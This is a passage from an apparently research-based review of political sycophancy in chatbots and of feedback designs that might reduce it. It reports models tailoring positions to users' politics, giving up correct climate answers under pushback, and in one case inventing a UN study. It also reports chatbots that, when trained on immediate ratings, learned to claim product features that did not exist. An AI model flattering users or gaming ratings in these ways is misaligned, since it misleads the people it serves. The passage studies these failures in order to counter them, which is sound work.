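Some of their other results count against the idea that models imagine a left-leaning academic is asking. If models were trying to please such a person, telling them that someone else was asking should have moved their answers to the right. Introducing the user as an ordinary American or a retiree moved them right by only 0.03 to 0.04 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative cue on the same questions. The models also placed the unidentified user at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the middle. And a model that treats the Democratic answer as correct may assume that anyone who asks wants to hear it.

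Most of the pattern therefore arises because the models already lean left and have little room to move further left, though their guesses about the user may also contribute. Either way, a test that gives the model no information about the user is a poor guide to how it will answer someone who says they are a Republican.

### When the label and the opinion disagree

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of cue separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and gave each one a short, neutral news report with evidence for both sides. In one report, after air-quality rules became stricter, investment in new renewable energy projects rose by 22 per cent and manufacturers' compliance spending by 12 per cent.

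They asked 13 models for a brief opinion on each report. The prompt either gave no information about the user or included a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion with no group label, or both. Three AI judges then scored the responses from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

All 13 models moved towards the politics of the group in the label, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also moved towards the user's stated opinion, but the models that followed labels most closely tended to follow opinions least (rank correlation −0.76). The table shows the gap between the average response to right-leaning cues and the average response to left-leaning ones for three of the models.

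| Model | Gap from group labels | Gap from stated opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative figure means it moved away from the opinion the user stated. Kimi would have seemed unusually resistant to sycophancy in a test that used only stated opinions, but labels affected it more than any other model.

The two cues together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. When they conflicted, the answers sometimes shifted toward the label instead of the stated opinion. For users described as "Committed Conservatives" who expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi's answers moved 6.9 points to the right and those of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, moved 6.8. A conservative who supported stricter pollution rules, for example, might get an answer that was written for conservatives in general and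 contradicted what they had just said.

Answers tailored to a label look balanced only by comparison with answers tailored to an opinion, although Fu and colleagues warn that this apparent balance makes the tailoring hard to notice. The judges found that 9 per cent of answers left out one side's facts or arguments when the model had no information about the user, 20 per cent when it had a label, and 28 per cent when it had an opinion. The shares that treated one position as the only defensible one were 18, 30 and 38 per cent respectively.

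The instructions may have made the tailoring both stronger and harder to see, because they told the model that it was writing for a user with a particular background and not to mention the user's social category. The scores are also imprecise. On 100 responses to both cues, the judges' average scores correlated at 0.63 with human ratings, so small differences between models may mean little.

### Six systems asked about abortion

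People rarely start a chatbot conversation with a paragraph about their political group. To make the audit resemble ordinary use, Timoneda had scripted users reveal their views over seven turns. The users then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and twice pressed for a straight answer without indicating which one they wanted. The audit included 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and user, for a total of 7,500.

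Two AI judges scored each position on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They counted an answer as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own, even if it fairly described both sides. The table's last column shows each system's lowest and highest average positions across the five groups of users, who ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

| System | Refusals | Lowest and highest average position |
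|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers for most groups |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | No positions |

GPT-5.5 took a position with nearly every user, and that position depended on the user's politics. Its answers to strong liberals favored legal abortion in nearly all cases, while its answers to strong conservatives were close to a compromise. This difference remains even if every refusal is scored in the way that would weaken it most. DeepSeek's positions varied far more, but it took a position in only about a quarter of its answers.

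Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in only about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Some of the positions it gave conservatives were liberal and others were conservative. It took a position only 65 times in total, too few for the audit to establish whether the user also affected which position it took.

A refusal can also come too late to keep a system neutral. DeepSeek's replies moved towards users' views while the users were still describing them. Its last reply before the question averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, so many of these users would have seen some agreement before DeepSeek declined to take a side.

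The same system can behave differently on another contested topic. On Catalan independence, Claude refused 96 per cent of the time, whatever the user's view, while DeepSeek answered most users and sided with them. Behaviour can also change between versions of a system. In February 2026, when Grok 3 took a position, it averaged 9.2 on the abortion scale with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. By July, Grok 4.3 was still siding with conservatives, but its answers to strongly liberal users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7.

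Counting every refusal as a neutral 5 would have hidden most of that change, since the two versions would then average 5.10 and 4.72. Timoneda could compare the versions only because the earlier conversations had been saved, as Grok 3 is no longer available for testing.

### Do the facts change too?

Timoneda's questions about climate change come closest to testing whether models tailor facts. On the scale used for the answers, 10 means that warming is serious and caused by humans. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral all averaged at least 9.8, even with users who strongly doubted the science. Gemma never took the sceptics' side on average either, but it took a position in only 52 to 58 per cent of its answers to them, compared with at least 96 per cent of its answers to other users.

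Grok was the exception, averaging 9.6 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves but 6.8 with strong sceptics. In most of its answers to sceptics, it attributed climate change to humans but played down its seriousness. Seriousness is partly a matter of judgement, but in 22 per cent of its answers to one group of sceptics and 31 per cent to the other, Grok described the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated. Agreement with the user cannot fully explain the lower scores, because Grok also averaged only 8.4 with users who strongly accepted the science.

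All six systems condemned Nazism, including to users who expressed sympathy for the Nazi period. An additional test on vaccine safety suggested that the systems' firmness on climate change extends to other scientific questions.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that chatbots generally give each political side different facts. They are weaker evidence about the unemployment question. A wrong answer about climate change, vaccines or Nazism could embarrass a company, so developers have good reason to prepare their models for those subjects. They have less reason to prepare them for a mistaken belief about the unemployment rate in 2017.

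A report by UNESCO and University College London, published in November 2026, seems to contradict Timoneda's climate results. The researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers to climate questions, first with simple disagreement and later with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), every model gave way, and some even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. About eight in ten of the changes came at the first disagreement, before the user had offered any evidence.

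Every model gave way to pressure, but not necessarily every time. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that models explained established climate facts correctly 88 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the test. A fall of 35 points from 88 per cent would still leave 53 per cent of answers correct.

The two studies also applied different kinds of pressure. Timoneda's users stated their views before asking, then pressed for a direct answer without telling the system it was wrong. Pressing moved Grok's climate answers closer to the science. The users in the UNESCO study rejected an answer the model had given. In their work on training stages, Yao and colleagues found that yielding to a user's stated views and yielding to objections are separate weaknesses, so a system can resist a sceptic's opening remarks and still abandon a correct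 answer when the sceptic objects. Timoneda also cites research in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

On climate change, most people who object to a correct answer will be sceptics. A model that gave way equally to all users' objections would therefore give sceptics more false answers than other users, even if it wasn't tailoring its answers to their politics.

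In 2025, Clara Lachenmaier, Judith Sieker and Sina Zarrieß compared direct questions about political facts with loaded questions that take a falsehood for granted. An example of a loaded question would be "Why did unemployment rise so much under Obama?" They found that models had considerable difficulty rejecting users' false beliefs. The finding is relevant to the Republican in the example, who also asks a leading question, but models may have this difficulty too whatever the user's politics.

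A model can change the emphasis of an answer without making it false. *AI Pandering*, for example, found that ChatGPT's and Grok's answers varied in confidence. If a chatbot tells a Democrat that unemployment "fell sharply" under Obama and tells a Republican that it "fell by some measures", a test that scores answers only as true or false would miss the difference.

Models can also send users to different sources. The campaign group Global Witness tested three chatbots with two invented users. The first doubted that Covid-19 was real and wanted information from online influencers, while the second liked scientists and preferred institutions and mainstream media. According to the AI Incident Database, when asked whom to trust on climate, Grok recommended climate conspiracists to the first user and climate scientists and journalists to the second. MetaAI gave both users very similar messages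 about climate.

The first user had asked for influencers, so Grok was partly following a stated preference, but that does not excuse everything it did. The Nerve reports that some of the influencers had claimed that the environmental movement caused the Holocaust, and that Grok invented a United Nations study when asked about net zero. The test had only two users, so it cannot show how often Grok responds this way.

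### Profiles and memory

Many chatbots now store information about their users, so a political cue can affect an answer long after the user gave it. A Republican user might mention in March that they voted for Trump, then ask a neutral question about unemployment in June. Someone who saw only the question would not expect a tailored answer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who tested personalisation as well as preference data, found that a matched user profile raised sycophancy by 6.97 percentage points. MIT EECS similarly warns in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) that context from long-term conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's viewpoints and may make it less accurate. In an older experiment, described in *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues gave models biographies of German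 voters and politicians and also found sycophantic responses. Biographies linked to some parties, such as the far-right Alternative für Deutschland, had a stronger influence than others.

A user profile can also improve an answer. An economist may want detailed unemployment statistics, while a first-time voter may want an explanation of what the rate measures. Neither change alters the facts or takes a side. The 6.97-point increase in average agreement does not measure the size of political tailoring, because the average does not show how much of the increase concerns politics.

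Timoneda's audit suggests that a system can identify a user's politics without fitting its answers to them. In conversations about abortion, climate change and Catalan independence, all six systems could identify the user's politics. In the abortion conversations, the user later asked whether people should have free access to guns, which had not come up before. Only Grok fitted its answers about guns to the user's views on abortion. Gemma refused to take a position, and the other four systems gave answers that did not depend on those views.

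### What causes the tailoring?

The ratings people give during training are only one possible cause, and the table compares them with three others. These causes can operate together, but they lead to somewhat different expectations.

| Possible cause | Expected difference between left and right | Expected effect on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Raters reward agreement | Small, after allowing for the model's starting position, if both sides like agreement equally | The model confirms errors too, except where raters favour the correction |
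| The model treats the cue as an instruction | Small, after allowing for the starting position | Facts stay the same unless the user seems to want a partisan account |
| The model learned group stereotypes from text | Larger for groups whose views the text describes more clearly | The model repeats errors commonly linked with the group |
| Developer policy | Depends on the company's aims | Facts stay firm on topics the policy covers |

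The asymmetry is poor evidence for choosing between these explanations because, once the ceiling is taken into account, most of the larger rightward shift could arise under any of them. Models' answers to factual questions are more informative. If raters' taste for agreement were the only cause, models that mirror users on abortion should also lean at least somewhat towards sceptics on climate change. GPT-5.5 mirrored users on abortion but hardly moved on climate change. However, Sharma and colleagues found that raters also reward truth, and most raters may know enough about climate change to choose the correct answer. Firm answers on well-known facts are therefore compatible with a rater effect that still makes answers on obscure ones less accurate.

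Many audits use ambiguous prompts, so the models are probably responding in part to what they take to be instructions. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be a conservative asking for the model's opinion or a request to answer as a conservative would. *GermanPartiesQA*, a benchmark by Batzner and colleagues built from German voting-advice questions, compared prompts beginning "I am" with prompts beginning "You are", each followed by a politician's identity. The first describes the user and the second tells the model to play a role, but the study found no notable difference in the answers. It concluded that the models were adapting to the context they were given, and that "sycophancy" might be the wrong word for this.

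Törnberg and Schimmel reply that models predicted the user would want a Democratic answer even when the prompt contained no political cue. Another of their tests provides stronger evidence. Introducing the user as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also moved answers to the right, though by less than the explicit Republican label. That user did not ask for a conservative answer, and neither did Timoneda's users, who only described their views and then asked a question. Instruction-following probably increases the effects in questionnaires, but it cannot explain all the tailoring in conversation.

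The best evidence for stereotypes is that all 13 of Fu and colleagues' models responded to labels alone. The cases where the label overrode the user's own opinion are especially hard to explain as attempts to agree with the user, since such answers would presumably be annoying. They are consistent with a model applying what it has learned about committed conservatives' views to someone who doesn't share them. But a stereotype accounts only for the guess about the user's politics, and the gun-control results show that most systems could make such a guess without using it.

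Raters' demand for agreement remains a plausible explanation for the tailoring, mainly because of the evidence about how training works. None of these audits compared the same model's response to political cues before and after preference training, so none can show how much of the tailoring that training added. The strong negative correlation between following labels and following opinions is also hard to explain by a single taste for agreement, and Kimi's tendency to move against the user's stated opinion is even harder. Kimi's developer might have trained it to challenge opinions without anticipating that it would defer to labels, but that is a guess.

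Developer policy best explains the differences between systems, topics and versions. Soares and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's size and how far it moved towards the user, so choices made in later training could explain the differences. The models they tested shifted most on the economy and security, and least on corruption and democratic institutions. They suspect that companies apply stricter safeguards to the last two. In Timoneda's audit, even the systems that said almost nothing about abortion agreed with users about pizza toppings, so they could follow the user, but something restrained them on some topics.

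Grok's shift to the right between versions also matches xAI's stated dissatisfaction with chatbots it considered too progressive, though Timoneda cannot tell whether the company intended the change. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want their models to be politically neutral. Yet GPT-5.5 gave liberals and conservatives different positions on abortion, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered strong conservatives far more often than anyone else. According to Timoneda, neither company explains in its main public statement on political neutrality how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred, so these results are not clearly failures to carry out a policy.

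## Feedback designs that change who judges and how

Human ratings are only one possible cause of tailored political answers, but developers decide how to collect them. Some changes to the rating process counteract raters' mistaken beliefs but not their wish to support the person who asked. Most of the evidence about these changes comes from surveys and social media, where nobody used the ratings to train a model. It can therefore show that people's judgements improve, but not that a chatbot trained on those judgements would improve.

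### Raters who did not ask the question

The simplest change is to show a stranger the user's question and the two responses, and have the stranger rate them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would produce less sycophantic models, because the stranger may not share the user's mistaken belief.

Independent rating does less to reduce deference to the asker. Telling paid workers to choose as if they had written the question, as Anthropic did for HH-RLHF, may even encourage that deference.

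Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a hint that people rate differently when their own concerns are at stake. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own questions, the preference for the more agreeable response grew from 7.8 per cent for users' low-stakes claims to 16.3 per cent for high-stakes ones. Among HH-RLHF's paid workers, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9 per cent. Perhaps people want support most when a question matters to them, while paid workers become more careful as the stakes rise. But the datasets differ in other ways, so the contrast may have another cause.

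A developer could reduce deference further by hiding the user's wording from the rater. The rater would see the neutral question "What happened to unemployment under Obama?" above the same two responses, and would not know which answer the user hoped for. This would work only if the responses didn't reveal the user's view, as one beginning "You're right" would.

Only the user knows whether an explanation was clear to them or whether advice suited their circumstances. It would therefore make sense to keep users' ratings for clarity and usefulness, and to have other people judge factual accuracy.

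### Politically mixed panels

Strangers have political beliefs too, but a panel with equal numbers from each party can cancel out their biases if both parties judge the same responses.

In the earlier invented example, a baseline of 40 per cent chose the confirmation, raters' own beliefs shifted this by 15 points in either direction, and the wish to support the asker added 5. If a share m of the panel belongs to the asker's party, the percentage choosing the confirmation is

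40 + 15 × (2m − 1) + 5

On a panel that is 70 per cent Democratic, m is 0.3 for the Republican's question about Obama and 0.7 for the Democrat's question about Reagan. The panel confirms the Republican's error 39 per cent of the time and the Democrat's 51 per cent. On a balanced panel, m is 0.5 for both questions, so the middle term is zero and the panel confirms each error 45 per cent of the time.

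The last 5 points remain whatever mix of parties the developer chooses for the panel, because they favour the Republican when a Republican asks and the Democrat when a Democrat asks. Adding raters doesn't remove them either, and only makes the estimate of their size more precise.

The biases cancel out only if the two parties are equally biased. If beliefs shifted Republicans' judgments by 20 points and Democrats' by 10, a balanced panel would confirm the Republican's error 50 per cent of the time and the Democrat's error 40 per cent.

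Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested how accurate balanced panels are, using 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, while 1,128 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headlines and openings.

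The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When people could see which outlet had published an article, the average rating from a balanced group of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58. The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. With 22 people, the correlation with the fact-checkers' average reached 0.66. Each rating took about 36 seconds, so a panel of ten cost roughly 90 cents per article.

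This comparison somewhat favors the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers' ratings contains less random error than one fact-checker's rating and is easier to match. If the three were equally reliable, a fourth fact-checker would correlate with their average at about 0.72. A crowd of 22 therefore comes close to matching an extra fact-checker but probably falls short.

Balancing the crowd politically did not reduce its accuracy much. Democrats' ratings were closer to the fact-checkers' than Republicans' were, but a crowd of Democrats alone did not do significantly better than a mixed one. The crowd also did about as well on political articles as on others. When all three fact-checkers gave the same verdict, a crowd of about 26 could tell a true article from an untrue one at least 90 per cent of the time, but this fell to between 74 and 78 per cent when the fact-checkers disagreed.

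Later research is mostly encouraging. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* cites several experiments in which fairly small groups of non-experts were about as accurate as experts. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier work with less consistent results, including research in which well-informed crowds, even with help from algorithms, did worse than professionals.

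None of these crowds rated chatbot responses for training. A headline is short and not written to persuade a particular reader, while a chatbot can defend a false claim with several paragraphs of plausible argument. Allen and colleagues point out that their method suits a country with two parties of similar size. Where one group is much larger, it could outvote a minority that has the facts right.

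### How bridging works

A plain average favors whichever side supplies more ratings. Bridging corrects for this by giving more weight to approval from people who usually disagree with each other. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough.

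Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, designed the scoring system when the programme was still called Birdwatch. It treats a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and it assumes that

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Using only the ratings, the system searches for the values of leniency, quality and viewpoint that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings. Leniency accounts for raters who approve of almost everything. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, and the predicted rating rises when the rater's and the note's viewpoints have the same sign and falls when they have opposite signs. The system has no data on which party a rater supports, but the viewpoints it calculates correspond closely to left and right. A note's quality is the part of its popularity that viewpoint and leniency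 cannot explain, and it serves as the note's score.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and right-wing raters have a viewpoint of +1 and left-wing raters −1. Two notes each receive 80 ratings from the right and 20 from the left.

| Note | Average from the right | Average from the left | Plain average | Note viewpoint | Note quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loved by the right | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
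| Moderately liked by both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

For the first note, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for right-wing raters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for left-wing ones, which matches their ratings. This note has the higher average rating, but its quality score is less than half the second note's. Birdwatch required a score of at least 0.40, so it would have displayed only the second note.

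The fitting procedure also penalises large values, five times as heavily for quality and leniency as for viewpoint. If only five right-wing raters have rated a note, and all of them rated it highly, the fit with the smallest penalty explains their ratings mostly by viewpoint. With the same overall mean, the note's quality score would be only about 0.1. To score well, a note needs high ratings from people with different viewpoints.

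When Twitter surveyed its users in December 2021, those who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than those who saw no note. For notes chosen because at least 84 per cent of raters found them helpful, the reduction was 22 per cent. Twitter used that survey to choose its algorithm, so the 41 per cent figure probably overstates the effect. In a new survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, which included some notes that scored too low to be displayed, the reduction was about 26 per cent and did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

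Notes made people less likely to agree with a tweet's main claim, but had no clear effect on whether they called the tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accepted that the claim was wrong but still called the tweet "accurate" because they thought it expressed a larger truth. Chatbot raters might do the same, so asking them about a specific claim, such as whether unemployment rose, could produce better data than asking which response is more accurate.

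### Using bridging to train models

Bridging needs ratings from several people with different viewpoints, while a reply in a private chat usually gets one rating at most. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose a workaround for models that write notes. A reward model would learn to predict how various kinds of users would rate a note. The system would then calculate a quality score for the note from those predictions and use that score as the reward in training. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback, but they report no training run.

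*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model under the same name, but its feedback came from citations of scientific papers, so it does not test whether approval from opposing political camps makes a good reward.

X has meanwhile begun to let AI write notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a system in which outside developers can submit AI-written notes and human raters still decide which ones to display. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes another X feature, "collaborative notes", in which a language model drafts a note after users flag a post, and human contributors then rate the note.

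In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer, which they had not trained on ratings, on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched for evidence, including sources from across the political spectrum, and another wrote the note. The AI's 1,614 notes and 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts received 108,169 ratings.

Raters in the political centre scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The AI's success therefore came almost entirely from the left and centre, short of the appeal across political groups that bridging is meant to achieve. X displayed 13 per cent of the AI's notes and 18 per cent of the human ones, but that comparison is unfair to the AI. It could write a note only after enough users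 had flagged a post, so its notes usually appeared later and collected fewer ratings, and the scoring system gives such notes lower scores. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes had slightly higher quality scores than the human ones (0.21 compared with 0.18).

These results show that a model can write notes people approve of, and that careful instructions may be enough, but they do not show what would happen if a model were trained to maximise the score.

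### Approval from both sides is not truth

Bridging removes the part of people's approval that divides them along political lines. The remaining approval may reflect accuracy, but it may also reflect a pleasant tone or a mistake that both sides make. If raters of every party like to see the user supported, bridging counts that preference as quality and does not reduce deference to the user.

It can also reward evasion. Suppose the Republican who asks about Obama could receive three responses, and the overall mean is again 0.3.

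| Response | Average from Republicans | Average from Democrats | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rose | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Unemployment fell, with the figures | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Unemployment went up and down, and people remember those years differently | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The correction scores higher than the falsehood because each side gives it a little extra credit for being true. The third response scores highest. It contains no false statement and offends no one, but it leaves the user's error in place. A model trained on these scores would learn to avoid any fact that one side dislikes.

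Li and colleagues foresee part of this problem. They warn that models could settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and suggest rewarding originality as well. That might make the notes less alike, but an original note can still leave out an awkward fact. They also worry that a model trained for high scores could learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. The more persuasive the model, the weaker approval from both sides would be as evidence that its notes are accurate.

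Raters' comments in Li and Bakker's study show how much presentation matters. Raters praised good sources in 58 per cent of favourable ratings of the AI's notes, compared with 51 per cent for human notes, and were less likely to criticise the AI's notes as argumentative or biased. Critics called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often. The researchers did not check whether the notes were true, though good sources are a reasonable sign of accuracy and the outlets the AI cited had better records for factual reporting.

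For a chatbot, these objections suggest using bridging on contested questions, where developers usually want a fair account of both sides. For a question about the unemployment rate, it would be safer to check the figures first and use cross-party approval only to choose among accurate responses.

### Paying raters to be right

Paying raters for correct answers gives them a reason to set aside their party's line and their sympathy for the user. In surveys, small payments often narrowed the partisan gap in answers, though less on disputed topics. Payment does not help when a rater sincerely believes a falsehood. A Republican who is certain that unemployment rose when it did not will choose the false response because they expect to be paid for it.

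Someone also has to decide which answers are correct. Allen and colleagues considered paying their crowd to match the fact-checkers and chose not to. Many Americans distrust fact-checkers as biased towards liberals, and they could make the same complaint about a crowd paid to agree with them. Paid raters might also repeat official figures they don't believe, but that may be good enough for training a model if the figures are right.

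Professional fact-checkers' verdicts are an unreliable answer key for difficult claims. In Allen and colleagues' study, all three fact-checkers chose the same category, such as "true" or "misleading", for only 49 per cent of the articles. A rater paid for matching one fact-checker's verdict would often have lost money by agreeing with another.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' published figures provide a good answer key for questions about the unemployment rate. But a developer with a reliable key could score the model's answers directly, without raters. Paying raters for accuracy is more useful when the key covers only some of the questions. The developer could mix those questions in with the rest without revealing which they are, and pay raters for accuracy on them. Raters would then have a reason to be careful on every question, unless they learned to recognise the test questions.

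Another option is to use the raters' consensus as the answer key. The 2022 version of Community Notes did this, with influence as the reward instead of money. After a first round of scoring, the system compared each person's ratings with the labels the notes had received. It counted only ratings made before the results were public, to stop people from copying the majority. It dropped anyone who had matched fewer than 66 per cent of the labels, then scored the notes again. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of the raters.

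Scoring raters against the consensus avoids the need for an outside authority, but it penalizes people who are right when most others are wrong. Someone who kept rating accurate but unpopular notes as helpful could lose their influence over the final scores.

### Debate before judges with strong beliefs

Raters who lack the facts need evidence more than payment. In a debate, two AI advisers argue opposite sides of a claim and a person decides whether it is true. Debate is mainly meant to overcome the judge's own mistaken beliefs. It should also leave less room for deference, because the judge rules on a claim and there is no user to please.

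In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate with 121 claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 Americans as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Judges first said whether a claim was true, then questioned either two advisers who argued against each other or a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. GPT-4o played all the advisers and could cite both reliable and unreliable websites. After three rounds, the judges answered again.

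| Judges | Correct before and after a single adviser | Correct before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single adviser, a result the researchers emphasise, but about half of that difference arose because the single adviser made them less accurate. When the adviser argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5 per cent of the time. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over the single adviser was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. The case for debate over a single adviser is therefore weaker for sceptics, whose beliefs debate most needs to overcome.

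An adviser who is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline. The experiment shows that a second adviser protects people from a misleading one, but people might do as well with a chatbot that usually gives the right answer as with a debate.

The two groups of judges also differed slightly. All 68 people worked with the single adviser first. The researchers then chose 51 for the debates, partly because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 were hardly more accurate than the full group before hearing any arguments, but they may have been better at weighing them, and they had already practised the task.

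The team also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges. As with COVID-19, a single adviser who was wrong sharply reduced the judges' accuracy, and debates gave steadier results. These results are weak evidence of how human climate sceptics would respond. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent accuracy after debates, which was higher than the participants' own accuracy. AI judges would be much cheaper than people, but a model that plays a sceptic may give up a belief more easily than a real sceptic does.

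Rahman and colleagues did not train a model on the verdicts, and collecting enough of them to do so would take a lot of time. Each session took about 11 minutes, while ten of Allen and colleagues' raters together spent about six minutes on an article. Debates may therefore be worth the time only for claims that divide an ordinary panel. Li and colleagues suggest a similar use of debate in Community Notes, where one AI would attack a proposed note and another would defend it before people rated it.

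The two responses in a mixed pair take opposing positions, but neither answers the other. A developer could add to each response a short rebuttal of the other and measure whether raters then chose the correction more often.

### Ratings after the consequences are known

People who rate a response immediately have to guess how useful it will be, and the response can make that guess too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters the outcome before they rate the response. This would discourage a model from making pleasing claims that later disappoint users. It could also correct a rater's mistaken belief if the outcome plainly contradicts it.

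Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and exposing people to bad advice would be unethical, so the team simulates the outcomes. For example, a simulated customer wants a television with 8K resolution and can learn about the three on sale only by asking a chatbot. The customer chooses one or buys nothing. A language model then uses the facts about the product, not the chatbot's claims, to work out the result, such as whether the television has 8K resolution. The customer rates the chatbot after learning the result, so the chatbot cannot earn a better rating by lying about the product.

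The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 such comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. A larger Llama model simulated the customers, the outcomes and the ratings. When the ratings were immediate, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell. In the shopping task, the chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have. When the ratings came after the outcome, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

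They then had 200 people shop with the trained chatbots. In the table, benefit is −1 for a purchase that doesn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
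| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they liked the two chatbots about equally, so a developer relying on immediate ratings would have had almost no warning that one was misleading its users.

This is stronger evidence than the work on panels and debates in one respect, because Liang and colleagues trained models on the changed feedback and then tested them on people. But the feedback came from a simulated customer, and the effect on sycophancy outside the shop setting was small. On a general test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on ratings given after the outcome.

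A political mistake, unlike a bad purchase, rarely hurts the person who makes it. If a user repeats the false claim about Obama to friends who share their politics, the main consequence may be approval, and the user might then rate the falsehood even more highly than they would have at first. A developer could instead simulate an outcome in which the user later sees the official figures. But someone would have to choose which figures to show, so this method needs an answer key, just as payment does.

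## Feedback designs that change the reward

Developers can make feedback less biased by changing who judges and how, but Shapira and colleagues think they often cannot remove the bias completely. Developers can also leave the ratings as they are and change how training uses them, most directly by lowering the reward for agreeing with a user who is wrong.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

In the earlier invented example, the reward model scored confirmations of the Republican's error 0.5 higher than corrections, and training with a pressure (β) of 2 raised the share of confirmations from 30 to 54 per cent. Skipping preference training would prevent this increase, but the model would not learn the other things raters teach it, such as how to explain things clearly.

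Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would stop the increase. Of all possible models that confirm a false belief no more often than the starting model does, they chose the one whose responses differ least, by KL divergence, from those of the fully trained model.

That model has to keep the fully trained model's proportions within each group of responses. If training made a clear correction five times as common as a rambling one, that ratio should stay the same. Changing it would move the model further from the fully trained one without reducing agreement. Only the split between confirmations and corrections should change, and it should move back no further than where it was before training.

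Subtracting the same penalty, λ, from the reward of every agreeing response does exactly this. Since each response's weight is e^(β × reward), the penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing response by e^(−βλ). Agreement stays at its starting share when the two groups have equal average weights:

average weight of agreeing responses × e^(−βλ) = average weight of correcting responses

Solving for the penalty gives

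λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing responses / average weight of correcting responses)

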